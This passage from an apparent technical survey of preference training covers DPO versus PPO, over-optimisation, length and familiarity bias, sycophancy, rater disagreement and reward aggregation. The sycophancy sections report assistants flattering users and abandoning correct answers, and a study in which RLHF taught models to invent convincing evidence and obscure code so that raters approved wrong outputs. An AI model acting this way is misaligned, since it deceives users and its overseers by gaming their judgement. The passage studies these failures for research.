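The added term pushes up the probability of the preferred response, however well the policy already separates the pair. In the case with two contradictory comparisons, it rules out the policy that almost always gives C. But for any positive $\alpha$, the optimum becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the policy never gives C, even though the reference model gave it 20 per cent of the time and nobody objected to it. The term also trains the policy to imitate every preferred response. That would often be a mistake with Anthropic's red-teaming data, where many preferred responses were bad too.

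### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO has no reward model for the policy to query, but its results still get worse with too much optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and other colleagues trained open Pythia language models on the Reddit summarisation data from Stiennon and colleagues. They used three model sizes (1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters), three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 judged how often each model's summaries beat the ones in the dataset.

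For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a weak constraint, most of the largest models did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse, so the decline cannot come from repeated training on the same comparisons. The smallest models over-optimised almost immediately. IPO reached lower KL divergences than the other losses at the same setting, and with 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no decline, which supports Azar and colleagues' analysis.

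Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But their best-of-n curve, a quadratic in the square root of the divergence, fitted about as well, so the data do not show that DPO over-optimises in the same way as PPO.

The researchers attribute the decline to poor coverage. To test this without a language model, they trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences of actions. Whether they used DPO, IPO or SLiC, the network ended up giving substantial probability to sequences not in the data. The failure can therefore occur in a very simple setting, but the experiment does not show how much of the decline in the summaries has the same cause.

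Developers also cannot detect the decline from the usual training statistics. At a given model size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking pairs was clearly related to the win rate. To detect the decline, developers must generate responses and have a person or another model judge them.

### DPO against PPO

In their first test, Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-2 continue film reviews and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence. It also outperformed PPO trained with the classifier as its reward. DPO and PPO have the same objective here, so the difference must come from how well each method optimises it. Ziegler and colleagues had also found that PPO fell short of the optimum.

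When a 6-billion-parameter model summarised Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred the DPO version's summary to the human-written one about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for the PPO version. People who compared the two methods directly preferred DPO's summaries 58 per cent of the time. DPO's results also worsened less as sampling became more random. On news articles, which neither version had trained on, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 36 per cent of the time and PPO's 26 per cent of the time.

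The dialogue comparison provides less evidence about PPO because it used a stand-in for PPO, the best of 128 samples. The researchers had tried a publicly available PPO model but could not find settings at which it beat an untuned base model. DPO did about as well as the stand-in or better.

Xu and colleagues asked whether PPO had done badly in academic comparisons because of how people ran it. They found that three choices mattered most: normalising the advantages, using large batches, and updating the reference model slowly as a moving average of the policy. With these choices, PPO beat DPO in every experiment, from dialogue to programming. On a set of competition programming problems, their 34-billion-parameter PPO model solved 22.4 per cent when it could submit ten of 1,000 attempts, compared with 16.4 per cent for AlphaCode, an earlier 41-billion-parameter system. This result shows what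 PPO can achieve, but it is not evidence about DPO because AlphaCode is a different model.

Both papers compare complete training recipes. For example, a moving reference model allows more drift than the fixed one in standard DPO, much as resets do. The results are consistent if PPO is harder to run well but can gain more from careful tuning. Rafailov and colleagues hardly tuned $\beta$ for DPO either, so their figures may understate DPO's performance too.

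### Separating the data from the loss

In most comparisons of DPO with PPO, the two methods also train on responses from different sources. Standard DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, often written by another model, while PPO learns from responses that the policy generates during training. Developers can also use the DPO loss on new responses by repeatedly sampling pairs from the current policy, labelling them and training on them. If a reward model supplies the labels, however, the method again depends on a separate reward model and is exposed to its errors. PPO has the same limitation, since it trains on new responses but its reward model usually learned from comparisons that people made beforehand.

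Fresh responses help with the coverage problem. In the three-response case, if the policy had drifted to (0.01, 0.01, 0.98), about 39 of every 1,000 pairs sampled from it would compare C with A or B. If raters disliked C, the next round of training would lower its probability. A fixed dataset without C cannot provide this correction.

Experiments support this with either loss. Bai and colleagues had already found that online labels helped when they used a reward model. Xu and colleagues found that DPO's performance depended heavily on the mismatch between the policy's outputs and the dataset, and improved when the mismatch was reduced. Rafailov and colleagues had recommended that, if the model that wrote the responses is not available, developers first fine-tune their own model on the preferred responses and use it as the reference.

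Fresh responses may not explain all of PPO's advantage, at least with the tuning Xu and colleagues used. They also tested a version of DPO that repeats training with a learned reward model, and report that PPO surpassed the other methods in every case. IPO also has an online version, which is equivalent to a method from Nash learning, according to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024).

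DPO best suits a team that has good comparisons of its own model's outputs but little computing power. The team can train with an ordinary supervised loss and avoid the risk of a badly tuned PPO run. Reinforcement learning has the advantage when new prompts are plentiful but comparisons are scarce, because a reward model can score responses that nobody has compared. Reinforcement learning can also use a true reward, such as a unit test, directly and without preference data.

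A separate reward model can also help with privacy. In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, Cho and Sun (2026) study preference comparisons that contain sensitive conversations, such as a patient's questions about medication. A standard safeguard adds noise during training so that nobody can infer whether a particular record was in the data. With DPO, this noise directly affects the policy and can make it worse than the reference model. Cho and Sun add noise only to the reward model, which then re-ranks responses from the unchanged reference model. In tests with a 2-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's data, this worked better than existing private methods at every privacy level they tried.

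In 2024, Xu and colleagues wrote that ChatGPT and Claude had been trained with PPO, while DPO led many academic benchmarks. By 2026, Liu and colleagues called DPO the most notable method that skips the reward model, and Cho and Sun counted it among the standard ways to train on preferences.

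## From 2023: what raters reward besides quality

DPO removes the separate reward model but still learns from raters' choices, so any flaw in those choices affects both DPO and RLHF with a reward model. When a policy scores well but serves people badly, there are two possible causes.

A reward model can score an answer too highly because it has mislearned what raters want. If they chose detailed answers that also happened to be long, for example, it may reward length and give high scores to padding. A reward model can also make this error by faithfully learning raters' mistaken choices. If 60 per cent of raters pick a confident wrong answer over a correct one, the best-fitting reward model scores the wrong answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41.

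More comparisons can correct preferences that the reward model has mislearned, as long as they include cases where the longer response is not the more detailed one. This doesn't help when the raters' own preferences are mistaken. The survey *Bridging the Gap* (2023) points out that agreement among raters doesn't rule out such mistakes, because they may all share the same bias or have misread the same vague instructions.

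### Longer answers

Stiennon and colleagues had found that part of their summariser's advantage came from writing longer summaries. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the reward gained in RLHF came from length. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to general questions, Stack uses upvotes on answers to technical questions, and RLCD contains dialogues in which a language model deliberately wrote better and worse replies.

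The researchers grouped responses from before and after PPO into 20-token length bins and compared the average reward within each bin. Suppose 100-token answers score 0 and 200-token answers score 1, both before and after training. If the policy moves from 100-token to 200-token answers, its average reward rises by 1, but the average within each bin stays the same, so length explains the whole increase.

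| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that favour the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward-model score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens, before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over SFT, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over SFT, length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

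The Stack model was already writing close to the length limit, so it had less to gain from longer answers. On WebGPT and Stack, answer lengths before and after PPO hardly overlapped, which makes comparisons within length bins less reliable, so the researchers tripled the KL coefficient and repeated the test. The share of the gain not due to length was then 15 per cent on WebGPT, 57 per cent on Stack and 19 per cent on RLCD.

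The last row of the table comes from an experiment that replaced the reward model with a formula:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here $L$ is a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. This reward ignores the answer's content, yet policies trained on it did about as well as those trained on the learned reward. The judges were language models simulating human annotators, and they may themselves be biased towards longer answers. Length alone does not explain the result, however. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave longer text than PPO with the length reward, but won only 48 per cent of the time. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty kept the policy from repeating itself, so it had to add description to reach the target length.

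Much of the length bias seems to come from reward models learning raters' preferences badly. WebGPT's raters chose the longer answer only slightly more often than chance, but the reward model's scores followed length closely. A weak preference can dominate the scores when a reward model has learned little else, and this one correctly predicted only 61.5 per cent of new choices. Singhal and colleagues found that its confidence stayed low on most of its training pairs, and that its confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer response.

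Attempts to control length had mixed results. The larger KL coefficient cut WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 120, but the judges preferred them to standard PPO's only 45 per cent of the time. A direct penalty on length prevented the reward from improving on two of the three datasets. Changing the data worked better on Stack, where the researchers discarded pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often. The new policy averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the SFT model, and beat standard PPO 57 per cent of the time. The same treatment left the WebGPT reward model barely better than chance, and on RLCD it hardly reduced the correlation with length.

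They also added pairs that ranked a question's rejected answer above a good answer to a different question, which rewards relevance. On WebGPT, this halved the correlation with length and shortened answers to 139 tokens while barely reducing the win rate.

### Familiar text

Raters also seem to favour text that feels familiar. According to *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), research from 2025 named this preference typicality bias and described it as a partial cause of the narrow range of aligned models' writing. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites the bias as a root cause of mode collapse, in which a model keeps producing the same few outputs.

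The closed-form optimum shows how a slight bias could do this. Suppose familiar text is text the reference model finds likely, and raters' choices add a bonus of $\alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ to a response's score, on top of its quality $q(x, y)$. Substituting this into the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{q(x, y)/\beta}$$

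If three equally good stories have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and $\alpha$ is 0.1, raters prefer the most familiar story to the least familiar one only 52 per cent of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is 2, and the optimal policy produces the most familiar story 66 per cent of the time. At $\beta = 0.02$ the exponent is 6, and it produces that story 95 per cent of the time.

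*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* also cites an experiment in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. This is weak evidence for typicality bias, because maximising expected reward pulls a policy towards a single output even when raters have no such bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* notes that improbable text is often defective, so a rater who prefers familiar text will often be right about a factual answer, though perhaps less often about a story.

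### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found it in all five assistants tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave warmer feedback on an argument if the user claimed to like it. When a user questioned a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often backed down, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

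To test whether preference data encourages this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4 described how the responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and a logistic regression used these features to predict the rater's choice. It predicted 71.3 per cent of choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, but its effect was modest. No single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful responses.

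In a second experiment, the researchers generated a persuasive reply that agreed with the user for each of 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored this reply above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. The comparison favoured the agreeing replies, because each was the best of 4,096 samples according to a similar reward model, while the bare corrections gave no details. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply scored higher 45 per cent of the time.

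Crowdworkers who saw the same replies also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so flattery cannot explain their choices. They had no internet access and apparently could not always tell which reply was true. This is the study's clearest case of a mistaken preference, and a reward model that predicted the raters' choices perfectly would reproduce it.

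Sharma and colleagues found that using the Claude 2 reward model to choose the best of up to 32 responses reduced some kinds of sycophancy, while reinforcement learning against the same model increased others. They also noted that the policy was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began.

### When training amplifies sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out which direction the optimum moves in. Let $A(y)$ be 1 if a response agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it does not. In the notation used for the KL penalty so far, the change in how often the policy agrees is

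$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[A] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big(A,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)$$

Sycophancy therefore grows if agreeing responses have a higher average $e^{r/\beta}$ than the others. Suppose a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the reference model agrees 30 per cent of the time, and agreeing scores 0.5 higher than correcting the user. The optimal policy then agrees 41 per cent of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 98 per cent at $\beta = 0.1$.

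A reward model that favours corrections on average may still increase sycophancy. Suppose corrections always score 0 and agreeing replies usually score −1, but one agreeing reply in a hundred is charming enough to score 5. With weak optimisation ($\beta = 10$), agreement falls from 30 to 28 per cent. At $\beta = 1$ it rises to 44 per cent, because the exponential gives the rare charming reply much more weight. A check early in training could therefore suggest that the reward discourages sycophancy when stronger optimisation would increase it.

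Shapira and colleagues observe that the effect nearly vanishes if the reference model almost never agrees with the false belief. This holds only for moderate optimisation. In the simple version of the Sydney example, a model that agrees once in a thousand replies would agree 13 per cent of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. In their computational experiments, rewards often favoured agreement, and policies drifted in every configuration they tested.

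It is less clear how much of the sycophancy in real assistants comes from preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, after each stage of training. On three sycophancy tests, the models were on average about as sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning as after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. But much of the text for supervised fine-tuning came from larger models that had been through preference training, so the open models may have picked up its effects by imitation.

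Different tests also measure different behaviours. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, gave 13 models multiple-choice questions. Every pretrained model leaned towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and more so if the suggestion came from a professor. Abandoning an answer after a bare objection was largely absent from the pretrained models but appeared in every post-trained model, including those that had only supervised fine-tuning. In Yang and colleagues' tests, pretrained models often gave up correct answers under pressure, but the challenges included arguments and citations, so the two results may not conflict. Together with Sharma and colleagues' observation about Claude 2, these results make it unlikely that raters' preferences are the only source of sycophancy, but preference training could still make it worse.

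### Wrong answers that convince people

A policy can earn raters' approval by making its errors harder to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, another model of that size wrote a solution to a problem.

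For the reading task, the researchers trained one policy on a specialised reward model and another on a general one. The specialised model had learned from people's judgements of such arguments, and the general one from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For the programming task, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They instead rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

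They then hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the reading answers, and ten students with programming experience to judge the programs. Raters had three minutes for each answer and ten minutes for each program. They earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| | Reading, specialised reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
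|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely changed. After RLHF with the specialised reward, raters on the reading task were wrong more often than chance. They were not putting in less effort, since they used the full three minutes for reading both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it. When the researchers trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward, not PPO, caused the problem.

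The reading model already invented evidence before RLHF, but that evidence was sometimes irrelevant or contradicted the model's own answer. After RLHF, the invented evidence was more coherent. One wrong answer about academic publishing included invented figures for the economic benefits of open access, and a rater wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. The programming model wrote more tangled code after RLHF, so raters relied on running tests instead of following the logic. Wrong programs then passed all of the three to five tests that a rater wrote. One such program passed only 27 per cent of the dataset's full tests, while the version from before RLHF passed 58 per cent but failed the rater's first test.

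This limits how much new labels can help, because the same raters under the same time limits would have approved the errors again. The experiment covers two tasks and small models, and raters with more time would presumably have done better.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

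OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account on 2 May. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. As a made-up example, suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 0.8 higher. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.5, the honest reply wins by 0.6. Raising only the weight, to 1.5, makes the flattering reply win by 0.2. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report an experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

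OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and the company released it because of that result. The trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs ratings that the update had been trained on, so it was poorly suited to revealing that those ratings were the problem.

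By Sunday 27 April the company had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the measurements look good.

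A 2026 study in *Science* measured sycophancy in 11 models and its effects on 2,405 participants. It did not isolate RLHF as the cause of the sycophancy. Yang and colleagues summarise evidence that interacting with sycophantic models makes people less inclined to act for the good of others and more dependent on the model.

### Problems that better methods could solve

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which better methods could solve within RLHF, and fundamental ones, which call for other approaches. The problems they consider tractable include raters' mistakes from lack of time or attention and reward models that generalise badly from correct labels. Those they consider fundamental include people's inability to judge performance on difficult tasks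 well, a policy's ability to mislead them, and the exploitation of an imperfect reward under optimisation.

This division is separate from the one between mislearned and mistaken preferences. Some mistaken choices are tractable, because the rater would have chosen correctly with more time. This was partly true of Wen and colleagues' raters, since groups of people without a time limit had established the correct answers to the reading questions. Mistaken choices are fundamental when more time would not help, or when giving raters that time is impractical at the scale that training needs.

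Better instructions can fix part of the problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists vague criteria such as "helpful", time pressure and forced choices among the causes of unreliable ratings, and recommends letting raters answer "unsure" without a penalty. Instructions have limits, though. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for example, preferred responses with broken links. Asking more people helps only if most of them can recognise the better answer. With five independent raters, the majority is right 68 per cent of the time if each rater is right 60 per cent of the time, but only 32 per cent of the time if each is right 40 per cent of the time.

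A model can help raters by criticising the answer, breaking the task into parts, writing tests or arguing the other side. This is the most direct way to address persuasive errors, but Wen and colleagues point out that most research has not tested these techniques on subtle, misleading mistakes. They tried a different kind of help, a probe that checks a model's internal activations for signs that its output is wrong. The probe worked well on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but was little better than guessing on the model that RLHF had made misleading.

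Debiasing the reward model is best suited to cases where the model has mislearned human preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests for this by changing one feature of a response, such as its length, and comparing how strongly that feature predicts human choices and the reward model's choices. If the reward model depends on the feature much more than people do, it has mislearned their preferences.

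Developers can also debias a reward by deliberately departing from raters' preferences. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from rising above the reference model's level. In the simple Sydney example, it would subtract 0.5 from the reward for every agreeing reply, and the policy would agree 30 per cent of the time, as before. The penalty doesn't remove the sycophancy already in the reference model. Developers would need to know which of a user's beliefs are false, or the penalty would discourage the model from agreeing with true ones.

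*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can eliminate sycophancy, because a choice between two responses cannot fully separate being better from being more agreeable. This is an argument from the form of the data, not a measurement. Sharma and colleagues did get the Claude 2 reward model to favour more truthful responses without collecting new comparisons, by starting each conversation it scored with a user request for truthful answers. The reward model must already have been able to distinguish some true answers from agreeable ones, though its ordinary scores did not fully use this ability.

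## From 2023: raters who disagree

When raters share a bias, they agree on the wrong label. Raters also disagree on roughly a quarter to a third of comparisons, but standard RLHF still fits a single score to all their choices. The meaning of that score depends on why they disagree.

### How often raters agree

The early RLHF projects gave some comparisons to more than one person and counted how often two people made the same choice.

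| Project | Options | Two researchers | Researcher and rater | Two raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive continuations, 2019 | 4 | 62% | 44% | 38% |
| Reddit summaries, 2019 | 4 | 61% | 38% | 46% |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | 2 | 73% | 77% | 72% |
| InstructGPT | 2 | – | – | 73% |
| Anthropic's assistant | 2 | – | 63% | – |

The 2019 figures come from the appendix of Ziegler and colleagues' paper. The main text gives 38 and 46 per cent as the agreement between researchers and raters, but the appendix lists these figures as the agreement between two raters. Stiennon and colleagues found that raters agreed with researchers slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other, but the margins of error overlap.

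The four-way figures look much worse than the two-way ones, partly because two raters choosing at random would agree 25 per cent of the time with four options and 50 per cent of the time with two. Suppose raters prefer one of four outputs to each of the others by odds of 3 to 1, and the other three are equally good. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater picks the best output half the time and each of the others one time in six, so two raters agree on 33 per cent of four-way choices. If the same raters judged the six possible pairs instead, they would agree 56 per cent of the time.

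A rough correction for chance subtracts the chance rate from the agreement rate and divides the result by one minus the chance rate. This gives (0.61 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.48, for the researchers of 2019 and (0.73 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.46, for those of 2020, so the two groups agreed about equally well. The corrected agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers is 0.26, close to the 0.28 for pairs of raters judging Reddit summaries in 2019.

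No correction of this kind accounts for how hard the comparisons were. In the 2020 project, researchers agreed on about 65 per cent of the hardest pairs and 80 per cent of the easiest. Agreement varies as much in later datasets. *HREF* (2024), a test of instruction following, collected four judgements per comparison and found 67 per cent agreement on average, ranging from 60 to 74 per cent across 11 kinds of task. In *RMB* (2024), a test of reward models, annotators agreed on 70 per cent of comparisons for helpfulness and 86 per cent for harmlessness.

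An agreement rate also doesn't show why raters disagree. Two raters will agree 73 per cent of the time if everyone has the same taste but makes a mistake on 16 per cent of comparisons, or if nobody makes mistakes but 16 per cent of people have the opposite taste. Collecting more labels and taking a majority vote would remove most of the mistakes in the first case, but would discard the minority's preferences in the second.

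### Error, ambiguity and taste

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of disagreement in language data, groups the causes by whether they lie in the text, the task or the annotator. It also separates systematic variation, which a model could learn to predict, from random variation. The causes can combine, as when two social groups read an ambiguous sentence differently.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined individual raters' labels in two preference datasets. In MultiPref, four raters judged each of about 10,000 pairs and marked whether their preference was slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better, unless every rater saw a tie or only a slight difference. In MultiPref, 39 per cent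 of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2, 24 per cent did. In 11 and 15 per cent of pairs respectively, at least one rater significantly preferred the first response and at least one significantly preferred the second. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement.

Three of the researchers then read samples of diverging pairs and recorded the reasons. A pair could have several.

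| Reason for disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Several valid readings of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Level of difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one prompt, the user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other 53, and neither length is a mistake. In another prompt, the user wrote only "Pretend you are a postgresql server". One response described the model as a robust and scalable database, while the other displayed a command prompt and a question about what to do next. Raters who disagreed about this second pair may have had the same taste but different ideas of what the user wanted.

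Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences and much less from errors. The evidence supports this, but the final samples contained only 50 pairs per dataset, and the researchers' agreement about the reasons for disagreement was moderate. Researchers can also see from reading a pair that either choice is reasonable, but they can't tell whether a rater would make the same choice the next day.

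Some apparent differences of taste also disappear when people discuss them. In the 2020 summarisation project, researchers agreed on about 95 per cent of the comparisons they had discussed. They may have pointed out details that others had missed, settled on a common standard or given way. Ziegler and colleagues had noticed that most of their summaries had some fault, so a rater had to decide whether, say, an inaccuracy was worse than an omission. They suggested asking people to describe what was wrong with a summary, because people who disagree about which fault is worse may still agree that both exist.

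### Asking people in 75 countries

A few people often produce much of a preference dataset. When Bai and colleagues selected which crowdworkers to keep, about 20 workers produced around 80 per cent of the data. Five contractors supplied about half the data for *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project on answering questions with a web browser.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants described their values, their background and how they wanted a language model to behave, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. They chose the subjects, though for some conversations the researchers asked for one that was important to them or that people in their community disagree about. Participants rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without being given a definition of a good response, and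 the dataset links every rating to the rater's profile. The researchers told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer so that length would not distort the ratings.

On average, participants rated the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100, and most gave similar answers. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their own values. The average was 54, with a standard deviation of 26 and answers spread across the scale. The preferences people stated in the survey were only weakly related to how they later judged actual responses, though the survey and the conversations differed in several ways.

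PRISM is better for studying who wants what than for measuring disagreement about a given response. Participants wrote their own prompts, so two people who gave different ratings were usually reacting to different conversations. The sample includes census-matched groups from the United Kingdom and the United States, but overall it leans towards white, Western and educated people, and all participants spoke English.

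*Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) collected preferences from 15,000 people in several languages, using representative samples from five countries. These preferences varied considerably more than the responses of 21 leading models did. This limits what any comparison can reveal, because if all the candidate responses reflect similar values, a person with different values can only choose the least bad one. The researchers got more useful data by prompting a model to make the candidates differ, and released almost 200,000 comparisons collected this way.

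### How a 60–40 split becomes 98–2

Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer answer A and 40 per cent prefer B, and all of them are sure. The Bradley–Terry model gives A a score that is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, higher. If the reference model gives the two answers equally often, the closed-form optimum has odds of

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = e^{0.405/\beta} = 1.5^{1/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 1$ the odds are 1.5, so the policy answers A 60 per cent of the time, which matches the share of raters who prefer A. At $\beta = 0.1$ the odds are about 58, and the policy answers A 98 per cent of the time. A 51 to 49 split among raters also leads to 98 per cent at $\beta = 0.01$.

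Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call this preference collapse. They point out that the KL penalty is partly responsible, because it pulls the policy towards the reference model rather than the raters' split. If the reference model gave A only 10 per cent of the time, the policy would answer A 14 per cent of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 86 per cent at $\beta = 0.1$. Their alternative replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of weight 1, which makes the optimal policy proportional to $e^r$. The policy then matches the raters' 60/40 split, whatever the reference model does. For open-ended text the method needs a further restriction, because nonsensical strings so outnumber sensible ones that even a tiny probability for each would add up.

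Developers often widen the split before training by labelling each pair with its raters' majority choice. With three raters per pair drawn from the same population, the majority prefers A 64.8 per cent of the time, and the score gap grows from 0.405 to 0.61. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. This helps if the researchers' judgement is the standard, as it was in their project, but not if a project wants to record the minority's view.

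Collapse is better for the majority. If users are split like the raters and each is satisfied only by their preferred answer, a policy that always gives A satisfies 60 per cent of them. A policy that gives A at random 60 per cent of the time satisfies 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 per cent. Matching the split satisfies some of the minority, but fewer of the majority and fewer users overall. Satisfying everyone requires knowing, or asking, which answer each user prefers.

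Robert Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured how varied a model's outputs were after each stage of training. RLHF generalised better than supervised fine-tuning to new kinds of prompt, but its outputs were much less varied. Preference collapse could explain this loss of variety, as could a preference for familiar text or the maximisation of expected reward, which favours a single answer. Measuring variety alone cannot distinguish between these causes.

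### What a single reward model aggregates

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, mood or instructions. For example, a reward model trained on all of Anthropic's data has no input showing whether a rater was judging helpfulness or harm.

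They prove that the reward model then ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure named after a voting rule. The Borda count of a response is the average probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to another response:

$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible responses. The reason lies in the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss. Leaving out regularisation, the pushes on a response's score balance when

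$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

so the fitted model predicts the right total of wins for each response, even if it is wrong about individual pairs. A response with a higher score always has a higher predicted total, so the order of the scores is the order of the Borda counts.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random and a reward model that can assign any score to any response. None of these assumptions holds in practice. Raters usually compare outputs that the policy tends to produce, so a response's score depends on which other responses it was compared with.

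Even under ideal conditions, the Borda count can differ from the majority's choice. Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank three answers A, B, C and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with B and 60 per cent with C, for an average of 0.6. B wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, for an average of 0.7. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although most raters consider A the best answer. It would rank A first if C were not in the data.

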